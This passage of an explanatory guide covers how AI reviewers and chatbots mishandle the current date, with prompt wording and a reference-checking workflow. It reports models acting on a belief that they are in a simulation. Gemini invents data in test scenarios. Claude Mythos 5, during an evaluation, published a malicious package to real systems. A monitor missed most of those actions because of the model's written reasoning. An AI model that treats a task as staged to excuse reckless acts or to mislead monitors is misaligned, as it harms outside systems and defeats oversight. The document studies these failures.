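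Some of the treatment's answers cited American Community Survey figures for 2020–2024, which the Census Bureau had released on 29 January 2026. The latest five-year figures the judges knew covered 2019–2023. According to the log, all three therefore treated the newer figures as hallucinated.

On one of the quality measures, the control scored 1.35 and the treatment 0.96 (apparently averages). The project calculated that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand if the systems were equally good. Statistical significance doesn't rule out an error shared by all the judges, because that error would recur however many times they repeated the test. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, judges resisted reference answers that the researchers had deliberately made false, but here the disputed data was genuine.

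On 13 February, the project added the current date to the judges' prompt and told them to score according to the data available on that day. It deliberately did not mention the new release, so a judge would still have to infer from the date that newer figures might exist.

*Judge Pipeline Fixes* (2026), written before the repeat run, lists another change made at the same time as the date line. A length limit had cut off 92 of the Google judge's 234 responses (39%), so the project raised the limit. If that judge's scores improved, either change could be responsible. The other two judges would give a cleaner test of the date line.

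The date was only one reason the treatment scored badly. *DEC-4B-023* (2026), the next entry in the log, found that the treatment also scored lower on whether claims could be traced to their sources. The treatment named exact variables and values, each of which a judge could dispute. The control's vague statements, such as "about 15% according to Census data", gave the judges little to check. The project blamed the scoring rules for this result, and a correct date would not fix those rules.

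An audit transcript that Anthropic published contains weaker evidence of a date error. In 2025, an auditing agent, a model that questions another model to uncover hidden behaviour, reported that its target showed "systematic temporal confusion". Among the symptoms it listed was the target's belief that the year was 2025, which was correct.

The other symptom the auditor reported was that the target treated fabricated events from 2024 as fact. This part of the finding may have been correct, because Anthropic had trained the target on fabricated documents. But the report combined both symptoms in one sentence, so a developer who accepted the whole finding would also have accepted that the target's correct belief about the year was a fault. Using such findings to train the target could teach it the wrong date.

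## Checking news and factual claims

Today's news is newer than any model's training cutoff, so a reviewer model has to look it up. Without a search, it can correctly report only that it has no information about the event. In the best-known public failures, chatbots instead told people that real events had not happened or that real articles were fake. Most of these people were asking questions, not running a reviewer, but in a fact-checking system built on the same models, each such answer could become a false alarm.

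### Gemini 3 and the evidence for 2025

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of Gemini 3, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of trying an early version on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released the model. The model denied that the year was 2025, even after Karpathy gave it articles, images and Google Image Search results. It claimed that he had made them all with generative AI and that real Wikipedia entries were generated too, and cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof.

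Karpathy then noticed that he had not turned on the model's Google Search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted the date. According to BusinessGhana, it also confirmed headlines he had shown it earlier, such as a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong".

The search confirmed news that Karpathy had already supplied, but a user can forge an article far more easily than search results, so a fact-checker has good reason to treat uploads with caution. The model's mistake was to conclude that the news was fake because it couldn't confirm it. Karpathy also thought that his early version of the model had an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the training cutoff may not have been the only cause.

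The details in the thumbnails should worry anyone who uses a model to check pictures. A finding such as "this image shows signs of AI generation" doesn't mention the date, so an editor would have no reason to suspect that a wrong date caused it. An editor can test for this by giving the reviewer the same picture without its caption or date. If the reviewer no longer reports signs of forgery, they probably came from the assumed date and not from the picture.

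### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen", and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had caused the confusion. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise.

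Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the other two did better. According to a repost of Wired's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that it had no information about an invasion and that none had happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025. It then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Even its first reply was safer than ChatGPT's because it gave that cutoff date.

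Both systems may have denied the raid without assuming a wrong date, since they could not have learned of a raid a few hours earlier just from knowing the date. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so its information was probably only weeks old. Both systems inferred that the raid had not happened because it was unfamiliar to them.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff, which it gave as September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in a Columbia Journalism Review article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When the centre put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably the same both times. The centre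 concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. It called the failure to search a product defect, because OpenAI advertises search as a way to keep answers current.

The table also includes, with these tests, one that Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, reported on 5 January. The question was whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro.

| Test | System | Use of search | Answer |
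|---|---|---|---|
| Wired, 3 January | ChatGPT | Apparently none | Denied the capture |
| Wired, 3 January | Perplexity | Unclear | Denied the capture |
| Wired, 3 January | Claude | After a first reply from memory | Confirmed it |
| CJR, 5 January | ChatGPT | Yes | Confirmed it |
| Republic World, by 5 January | ChatGPT | Drew on news reports and social media posts | Called the reports speculative |
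| Republic World, by 5 January | Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | Cited several sources | Confirmed it |

CJR makes a strong case that the cutoff doesn't excuse ChatGPT's answer to Wired. But CJR's explanation doesn't cover the answer Republic World got, where ChatGPT had reports of the capture and still rejected the premise. For each finding, an operator therefore needs to know whether the reviewer searched and whether its verdict agrees with what the search returned.

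A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that such a flag can lead a system to spend less computing power and answer from old data. A fact-checking system with this kind of filter would do the least checking on the most surprising claims, which often need it most.

### What an empty search is worth

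A search that finds nothing can be good evidence against a news claim, although an empty memory is not. Suppose that half of the claims a fact-checker receives are true, and that searches never turn up reports of false ones. If an event as large as the capture of a president really happened, a search a few hours later would almost always find reports. Let the chance of finding none be 2%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search is

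(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 2%.

Without a search, the model's failure to recognise the event would leave the probability at 50%, as with post-cutoff references. Between these two lies a claim about a vote in a small town. If a search would miss a genuine vote 60% of the time, the probability after an empty search is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

An empty search would justify calling the first claim doubtful, but not the claim about the vote. These figures are invented. The chance of missing a genuine event also depends on how long ago it happened. In the first minutes after a raid, a search might find nothing, even if the raid involved a president.

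### Wider studies of chatbots and news

Larger studies show that chatbots often get the news wrong, but they provide little evidence about how often dates cause the errors. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists in 18 countries ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 responses had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing affected 31% of responses, factual errors 20% and missing context 14%. Some responses had more than one of these problems.

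Some of the factual errors did involve outdated knowledge. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the correct date of Francis's death while still describing him as pope. A reviewer that made the same mistake might "correct" a genuine article about Pope Leo, but the study tested answers to questions, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

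The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August 2026 that several chatbots had given it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims, including AI-generated images. Some did so even after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. Accepting a fake image is a miss rather than a false alarm, and a model can make this error without assuming the wrong date.

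Full Fact has since begun testing AI models regularly, and its first report is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade article from Disrupts, describes a ten-week audit of five models, which found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. Failures like these could come from old knowledge, a failure to search or a bad source, and each cause would need a different remedy.

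### When real news looks like fiction

When Karpathy used Gemini 3, it accepted the current date once it could search. Other users found that even when the model had both the date and the evidence, it could still treat them as fiction or a test.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes from the lightly summarised reasoning that Google showed her. The model decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025 and took GPT-5, a real model, for part of that imagined future. Its edits gave no sign that it had read the newsletter as fiction.

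This case shows how the error can stay hidden in editing, a task close to reviewing. Editing a short story means checking flow and consistency, the approach described in Gemini's reasoning, but editing a news report also requires checking whether each statement is true. If a reviewer silently treats a news report as fiction, it may pass a false claim because the claim fits the rest of the report.

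In February 2026, another user collected examples from Gemini 3 Pro with search. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the search results' 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term as signs of satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the leading AI models, it reasoned that the search results were full of speculative ones, such as GPT-5.2. In a third case, it concluded that the news it had found was almost certainly simulated. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, which the model took as further evidence that someone was testing how it handled made-up scenarios.

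The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, although the model spent a lot of time and computation reaching them. Grading only the answers would therefore have missed most of this date confusion. But some answers were still at risk. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as if it were current news. A reader couldn't tell such a forecast from a report, and a reviewer that checked real articles against it would raise false alarms.

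*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* mentions another user who saw the model doubt the date and even its web searches in a substantial share of sessions in the code editor Cursor. Like the forum posts about logs and code, these reports don't show how common the problem is.

### Three explanations

Blair suspected that Google had put the model through too much reinforcement learning on tests. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a developer rewards a model for successful results. A model that has spent much of this training on artificial tasks might learn to expect a test everywhere. If that habit also raised its scores, Google would have had no obvious reason to remove it.

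In support of this, Blair reported that the model gave a 10% to 65% chance that it was in an evaluation even during a casual coding task that needed no web search. But asking the model for that estimate introduces the idea of a test. The model could also reproduce a "canary string", unique text that test makers put in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training data. This suggests that some test material got into the training data, but the string also appears on ordinary web pages that discuss it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Google filters its data by the contents of tests, not by the string.

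A second explanation starts from pretraining. Any mention of late 2025 in a model's training data was written before then, so it comes from forecasts, plans or fiction. When a prompt contains such a date, the model may continue it as the same kind of writing. This fits the quoted reasoning, in which the model repeatedly picks out recent dates and unfamiliar names. It also fits Gemini 2.5, which told forum users in 2025 that their dates were in the future. But every developer trains on text of this kind, so although pretraining can explain where the suspicion starts, some difference in later training must explain why Gemini 3 seems to have been so prone to it.

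The third possible explanation is a side effect of security training. Attackers try to control models by planting instructions in documents and web pages, often with a false story about the model's situation. Training a model to resist such stories might also make it resist true but surprising ones. Karpathy's case fits this explanation well, because the model rejected what he uploaded and accepted what its own tool found. The other cases fit less well. Some doubt about search results makes sense because they can carry planted instructions, but Gemini also treated the date in its system prompt as doubtful, and the system prompt is normally the source a model should trust most. Nobody has offered direct evidence for this explanation.

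All three explanations could be true at once, but they imply different behavior. If pretraining text is the cause, the model should be less suspicious when a prompt has a date from before the cutoff and no recent names. If the model has learned to expect tests, it should be suspicious of an artificial-looking task whatever its date. If security training is the cause, the model should doubt the same fact more in an uploaded document than in the system prompt. Users' anecdotes vary all of these conditions together, so they cannot show which explanations are right. Google DeepMind has since studied the question with training experiments.

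### What a model does in a world it thinks is staged

A model that mistakes real material for fiction may also treat it differently. Google DeepMind studied Gemini's reasoning in three sets of artificial scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically. In one scenario, a clinic's patient records must be complete before an audit, but some data are missing. The model can report the gap or invent the data.

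The researchers used a language model to judge how Gemini had acted and what kind of situation it thought it was in. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it reasoned that it faced a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run, it reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation", which would be a serious fault in a fact-checker.

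Google DeepMind stresses that this is an association, so the belief may not have caused the behaviour. The scenarios were also artificial, so Gemini was right to doubt them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 behaved as the researchers intended in the same scenarios, which suggests that not all models share this pattern.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in 2026 during which some Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious Python package on PyPI and reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security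 certificates, and partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. The model published the package, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

A fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September mentions the date again. An internal research model saw that the date was June 2026 and raised the possibility that it was in a "future-dated" sealed copy of the internet. In a later simulated test, a model saw that the date was 1 August 2026 and reasoned that the real year was 2025. The test was in fact artificial, but the same argument would have led the model to that conclusion on the real internet.

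The September assessment gives reasons to doubt that the wrong date caused the break-ins. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs from the incident, without the earlier conversation, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model was interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, so the 2026 date may have been as much an excuse as a cause.

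A further experiment supports that reading and indicates that a correct date alone would probably not have stopped the model. Anthropic returned to the point just before the model committed to the attack and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as it had before. It abandoned the original route only when a line in the output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

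The assessment is also relevant to the explanations for Gemini's behaviour. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one, which resembles Blair's theory. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used a simulation to justify reckless or dishonest acts in only about 0.025% of training episodes, and that this became rarer as training went on. It did not identify a single root cause.

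Such reasoning can also mislead a second model that reviews the first. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor for sabotage and reckless behaviour, built on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in if that model had not identified the harm in writing.

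## Stating the date in the prompt

An operator can correct a reviewer's assumed date by putting today's date in the prompt, but the reviewer will still have no information about papers published since its training cutoff. The prompt should therefore also state the cutoff and the gap between the two dates, warn that unfamiliar recent items are normal, and forbid findings based only on the reviewer's failure to recognise something.

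### A sample instruction

In the running example, an editor checks a manuscript on leak detection on 6 December 2026, using a model whose training data ends in January 2026. The instruction could read:

> Today is 6 December 2026. Your training data ends in January 2026, about ten months ago, and you may also know little about the last few months before that. This manuscript may therefore cite papers, software and events that are new to you, which is not evidence of a fault. Do not report an item as false, invented or nonexistent only because you do not recognise it. List it under "To look up" instead. Do report publication dates later than today (unless the entry is marked as forthcoming), details that contradict each other, and any other fault you can show from the text. For every finding, quote the entry and give your reason.

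Line 1 corrects the assumption that it is still January. It gives the full date because the year alone would not show whether a November 2026 paper is already out. The review software should fill in the date each time it runs, since a date typed by hand is right for only one day.

Line 2 supplies the cutoff because models often get their own wrong, as Grok-4 did by about a year. The operator should take the date from the developer's documentation, such as the help page where Anthropic lists its models' cutoffs. Also stating the gap between the cutoff and today's date means the model doesn't have to calculate it.

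Line 3 prepares the model for unfamiliar names. Line 4 bans any finding based on unfamiliarity alone and has the model add the item to a list instead. It covers older papers too, because even among these, most unrecognised references are genuine. A manuscript with 15 post-cutoff references would add 15 entries to the list, or half an hour of work at two minutes each. The list could grow much longer if the model also became unsure of many older references, as GPT-5.1 did when reminded of its cutoff.

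Without line 5, a reviewer that has just read two lines about not raising alarms might miss a real error, such as a reference dated March 2027. Line 6 lets the editor check whether the model obeyed line 4. If a reviewer without a search tool gives "no such paper exists" as its reason, it has disobeyed line 4.

Under this instruction, reference 23 belongs on the "To look up" list, and so would an invented reference with the same date.

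The instruction deliberately omits any assurance that the manuscript is genuine. A line such as "this is a genuine submission" might discourage a reviewer from treating the material as staged, but the reviewer's task is to doubt the manuscript. The line might not work anyway, since Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated even the date in its system prompt as suspect.

### Where to put the lines

Line 4 forbids only one specific reason for a finding. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* offers a reason to keep the ban this narrow. A broad prohibition such as "do not infer" can make Gemini fail at basic logic or arithmetic. Similarly, a reviewer told "do not question dates" might overlook a paper that cites work published after its own submission.

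Google also warns that in complex requests the model may drop restrictions that come too early, and recommends putting them at the end, after the source material. The editor could keep the whole instruction in the system prompt and repeat line 4 after the manuscript.

Cost affects where the date should go in the prompt. Developers offer prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the beginning of a prompt if it hasn't changed. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the unchanging parts first and the changing parts last. A time given to the second at the top of the prompt would prevent reuse between requests. A date without a time changes only once a day and is precise enough for checking a reference list. A log review also needs the time, which the operator can put near the end.

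### The developers' own wording

Anthropic's consumer apps use instructions close to lines 1 to 4. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, includes the version of 9 November 2026. That version gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and has a placeholder for the current date. It instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date. Under these instructions, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after the cutoff that it can't verify without a search.

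This is a good rule for conversation, but a reviewer that followed it might leave reference 23 out of its report. The editor would then not know to check the paper, which is why line 4 is a request for a list.

In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison quotes a 2025 version that gave the date in its second sentence. The later prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the date only once, a few lines from the end. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) notes that this placement makes sense for caching.

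Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean page that includes the prompt in English, also requires Claude to flag any web address, identifier, figure, name or fact it can't verify at the point where it states it. An operator could apply this rule to a reference checker, where an unverified claim that a DOI is invalid can do as much harm as an invented DOI.

The Opus 5 prompt also includes a notice about events after the cutoff. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. The prompt explains that Claude knows about this only from the notice and instructs it not to deny the suspension. It also lists the current Claude models by name. Such a list might have prevented Cursor's BugBot from rejecting the name of Claude Sonnet 4. Operators can add a few facts that come up often, but someone has to keep the list up to date,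 and it can't cover every new paper.

A home-made reviewer doesn't get any of this wording automatically. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published prompts apply to the Claude apps, not the API. Even in the apps, the published version covers only some chats with web search turned off.

Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces wording that Google has suggested for Gemini 3 Flash. One passage requires the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries for time-sensitive questions, and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives the model's cutoff as January 2025. The first passage covers only searches, so an AI reviewer could obey it and still reject a paper because its date seems to be in the future.

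Both lines can also become wrong. Tabbit advises that the application replace the year each time it runs. If an operator pasted the text unchanged, the year would be wrong from 1 January 2027. The cutoff line would already be wrong in a reviewer built on Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose stated cutoff is March 2026, although its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

Google's prompting guide has no date line, but it warns that Gemini may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. The guide's example is a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional, but the model may treat a genuine change since its cutoff as equally false. Google's remedy is to declare the supplied text the only source of truth. That would suit a judge that grades answers against a reference answer, but a citation checker would have to accept every reference in the manuscript. An operator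 can instead declare the date line, and any records supplied with it, the only source of truth.

OpenAI advises developers to leave the date out of prompts for GPT-5.5, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, because the model already has the current date in UTC. In an informal test that fits this advice, Willison (2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*) asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer. The answer was still right, and in French, when the added system prompt read only "speak french". An operator can run the same check on any model in a minute. If the date is correct, line 1 may be unnecessary, but the reviewer still needs the lines about unfamiliar papers.

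A date that the model's developer inserts can also conflict with one from the operator. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, an operator describes testing a scheduling agent that had to behave as if it were always the same day. The operator told four models to act as if the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5-mini answered 12 February and rated its confidence as high. An operator repeating an old review under its original date could have the same problem.

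### A reviewer with no date

Some models receive no date unless the operator supplies one. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) asked a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash for the time through Google's API. The model replied that it didn't know the current date. Once tanaikech's script put the date in the system instruction, the model could use it. Saying it didn't know was the right answer to a direct question, but a model checking references may never consider what today's date is.

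A model without a date can still make a better guess than its training cutoff. Let *L* be the time from cutoff to release and *T* the length of time that people use the model. If requests arrive evenly over that period, the average gap between the cutoff and a request is

L + T/2.

Claude Sonnet 4 has a declared cutoff of January 2025, and Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025. The lag *L* between cutoff and release, counted from the end of January, is about 3.7 months. If people use the model evenly for the next twelve months, the average request arrives around 21 November 2025, which is 3.7 + 6 = 9.7 months after the cutoff.

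The gap depends on which date marks the end of the model's knowledge. *System Card* (Willison, 2025) quotes the developer's system card, which describes training on public information from the internet "as of March 2025". The table compares that date with the model's declared, measured and self-reported cutoffs, counting from the end of each month.

| Date taken as the end of knowledge | Month | Gap to the average request |
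|---|---|---|
| Training data in the system card | March 2025 | 8 months |
| Declared cutoff | January 2025 | 10 months |
| Drop in measured knowledge | December 2024 | 11 months |
| Self-reported cutoff | April 2024 | 19 months |

If Claude Sonnet 4 always assumed that it was the end of January 2025, it would be wrong by 9.7 months on average. If it always assumed 21 November 2025, it would be wrong by three months on average. About 61% of the requests would arrive in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so 2025 is the best guess at the year but would often be wrong. These figures assume even use, and real use is not perfectly even. A reviewer that runs for two years would have an average gap of almost sixteen months.

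The same assumptions show how an undated reviewer should treat a reference with a recent date. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 is checking a paper dated 1 September 2025. Only 28% of the year's requests arrive before that day, so there is already a 72% chance that the date has passed. The citation is further evidence. Suppose that half of all manuscripts written after that date would cite something so new, but only 1% of those written before it would contain such a date, through a typing mistake or a forgery. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the date has passed:

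(0.72 × 0.5) / (0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.01) ≈ 99%.

The last two figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The result concerns only today's date, not whether the paper exists.

Some review tools accept only a fixed prompt and can't insert the date. In that case, line 1 could be replaced with something like this:

> Nobody has supplied today's date. People use models for a year or more after their training data ends, so today is probably near the end of 2026 and may be later. Do not report a date as being in the future just because it falls after January 2026.

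Line 2 would omit "about ten months ago", and line 5 would ask the reviewer to look for dates that conflict with others in the manuscript instead of dates later than today. The reviewer could still notice that a manuscript submitted in June cites a paper from September. It would miss some impossible dates that a reviewer given today's date would catch, which is a reason to supply the real date wherever the software allows it.

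### How far a stated date reaches

A model can repeat a supplied date correctly without using it in its other judgements, as the Stanford team found with verb tenses. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested something closer to a reviewer's reasoning by telling models to act as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date.

The researchers wrote three kinds of questions. The 675 factual questions were directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president was. The 303 semantic questions were about words with new meanings. For example, a model with a cutoff around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The 689 counterfactual questions were about events that a later development had altered. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 began after the cutoff.

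DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o answered under two versions of the instruction. On the factual and counterfactual questions, the models chose between two answers, and the researchers counted a success when the instruction changed a model's choice. For word meanings, they measured whether the definition moved closer to the older sense. The average success rate was about 82.5% for factual questions, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for counterfactual questions.

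The models therefore used the date when a question was directly about it, but usually failed to work out its consequences. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and 70.1% under the two instructions, compared with 15.2% and 12.5% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on about half, and GPT-4o on less than a quarter.

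These experiments moved the date backwards, so the models had to ignore things they knew. A reviewer has to move the date forwards and allow for things it doesn't know, which may be easier or harder. The results still support spelling out what the date implies. "Today is 6 December 2026" leaves the model to infer that it will see unfamiliar papers, while line 3 states this directly.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), a later study, improved on these results with prompts that make the model recall information before it answers. These prompts worked better than asking for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning, and helped most on the counterfactual questions. An operator could try something similar by having the reviewer first write down what the gap implies for the manuscript, such as that any reference from after January 2026 will be unfamiliar. The study did not test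 prompts that move the date forwards.

### Side effects of a date line

Changing the date in a prompt can change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues found that switching between two plausible dates changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. They tested six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, giving each the same 96 items from each of four benchmarks under nine dates. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between two runs came from the date.

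The average share of answers that switched ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's model to 15.9% for SmolLM3. One question was whether x² − 12 meets Eisenstein's criterion, a test for polynomials that can't be factorised. Mistral's model correctly answered yes when the date given was 10 February 2025, but when it was 25 November 2025, the model invented an extra condition and answered no.

Overall accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because most of these changes cancelled out. On average, about 12% of the items changed in one direction and 8.5% in the other. On a coding benchmark, 20.5% of SmolLM3's answers switched, but its score moved by 3.5 points. An operator who tracked only a reviewer's overall accuracy could likewise miss that it was now wrong about different manuscripts.

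The date also affected the quality of answers in ways that a right-or-wrong score can't capture. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers that the same model had given to the same instruction under different dates. The judge did not know which answer was which. It saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. Depending on the model, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of the pairs that differed. In twelve trials with identical answers, it never picked a winner. The date therefore changed the answers enough to affect the verdict, but this comparison doesn't show what happens when the judge's own prompt has a different date.

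These side effects are not a good reason to leave the date out. The date seems to cause about as much disturbance as an ordinary technical setting. Moving it by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items, and changing only the number of prompts processed together switched 4.2%. Leaving the date out of the instruction may not avoid the disturbance, since many chat templates insert one. The experiment also covered only small open models, and its questions did not depend on the date. For a reviewer that would otherwise reject every recent paper, the benefit of a correct date could be far larger than the disturbance.

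### Fixing and logging the date

A live review needs the real date, but when testing prompts, every run should use the same date. Suppose the editor tries the old prompt on 200 manuscripts on Monday and a new one on Tuesday, and 4% of the verdicts change. The new date alone might explain that. If both runs use Monday's date, the date can't be the cause. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date this way, logging it with every result and reporting it with the other settings.

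Some templates have a setting for the date, such as "date_string" in the Llama models. For others, the operator has to replace the default system prompt or edit the template. None of the eleven evaluation packages that the researchers audited fixes the date by default or records it as a separate field in its results. A few can save the complete prompt, which is the safest record because it includes whatever the template added.

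The researchers found a wrong date in the saved prompts of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The prompts for Llama 3.2 3B contained the date 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September. A log of the run's start time would have shown only the September date.

Fixing the date does not guarantee identical results on a commercial service, where the developer may insert its own date or change other settings. The operator should save as much of the prompt as is visible, along with the model's exact name and the time of the review.

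### When the supplied date is wrong

If the date in the prompt is too early, the reviewer flags genuine later items as being in the future, and if it is too late, the reviewer accepts events that haven't happened yet. Both errors can be hard to notice because the reviewer may state the wrong date with confidence.

Templates are one source of old dates. Zahran and colleagues report that Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 if the software doesn't supply a date. A reviewer using that date on 6 December 2026 would be more than 28 months behind, and could reject reference 23 and every other paper published since July 2024. Zahran and colleagues also found the fixed date 1 April 2024 in two prompts in simple-evals, an OpenAI evaluation package.

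Adding line 1 may not solve this, because the prompt would then contain two dates. GPT-5-mini followed the inserted date instead of the developer's, and a model with an old template might do the same. The operator should also set the template's date and read the complete prompt to check that the dates match.

A broken clock can also put the wrong date in the prompt. Computers that lose track of time may reset to 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000. Zahran and colleagues tested both dates, and accuracy changed by between −6.2 and +5.2 percentage points, much as it did with random dates. But those benchmark questions didn't depend on the date, whereas a reviewer's findings do. If the prompt gave the year as 1970, every reference in the leak-detection manuscript would seem to come from the future, and the editor would quickly suspect the clock. A clock that was three months slow would be harder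 to detect, because the reviewer might flag only reference 23 and one or two others.

An ordinary program can catch many of these errors before the review starts. It should reject any date earlier than the model's release or the last logged review. For Claude Fable 5, a date before 9 June 2026 must be wrong. Comparing the computer's clock with an outside time service would also catch dates that are too late.

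A one-day error in the stated date rarely matters when the reviewer is checking a reference list that gives only months and years, but it can hide an impossible timestamp in a log review.

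## Giving the reviewer a clock, search and records

Even with today's date in its prompt, a reviewer needs tools to find out whether reference 23 exists. Each tool repairs a different fault.

| Tool | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A wrong assumed date | What has happened since the training cutoff |
| Web search | Missing knowledge of recent events | Whether something exists that the search didn't find |
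| Register, such as a library index or package registry | Doubt about whether a listed item exists | Whether the item supports the claim, and whether an unlisted item exists |

A search can also correct the assumed date, as it did when Gemini 3 refused to believe that it was 2025.

### The order of work

The review should go through four steps for each item:

1. Read the clock. The review software should do this, not the model, and save the date with the findings.
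2. Compare the item's date with the training cutoff and with today. A date after today is a fault unless the item is marked as forthcoming. A date between the cutoff and today makes it a post-cutoff item.
3. Look up every post-cutoff item, whether or not the model finds it suspicious. Older items that the model doesn't recognise need the same check, especially those from the thinly covered months before the cutoff.
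4. Report one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A record agrees with the item's title, authors and date | Nobody |
| Contradicted | A record conflicts with the item, for example because its DOI belongs to another paper | The editor checks the conflict and asks the authors about it |
| Could not be checked | The search failed, or it worked and found no matching record | The software repeats a failed search, and a person looks for an unlisted item |

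*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* describes a workable order for checking references in step 3. Its corrected audit starts with the DOI and compares the title registered under it with the cited title. It then checks any arXiv identifier, comparing the cited title with both the first and latest titles there because authors sometimes rename papers. If neither identifier confirms the reference, the audit searches for the title in two large indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex.

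The reviewer needs to compare titles and authors as well as identifiers, because a falsified reference can have a working identifier. The audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, and nine of them combined parts of real publications with invented details. Two of the nine had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so checking only the identifier would have confirmed them.

### Why the third verdict is needed

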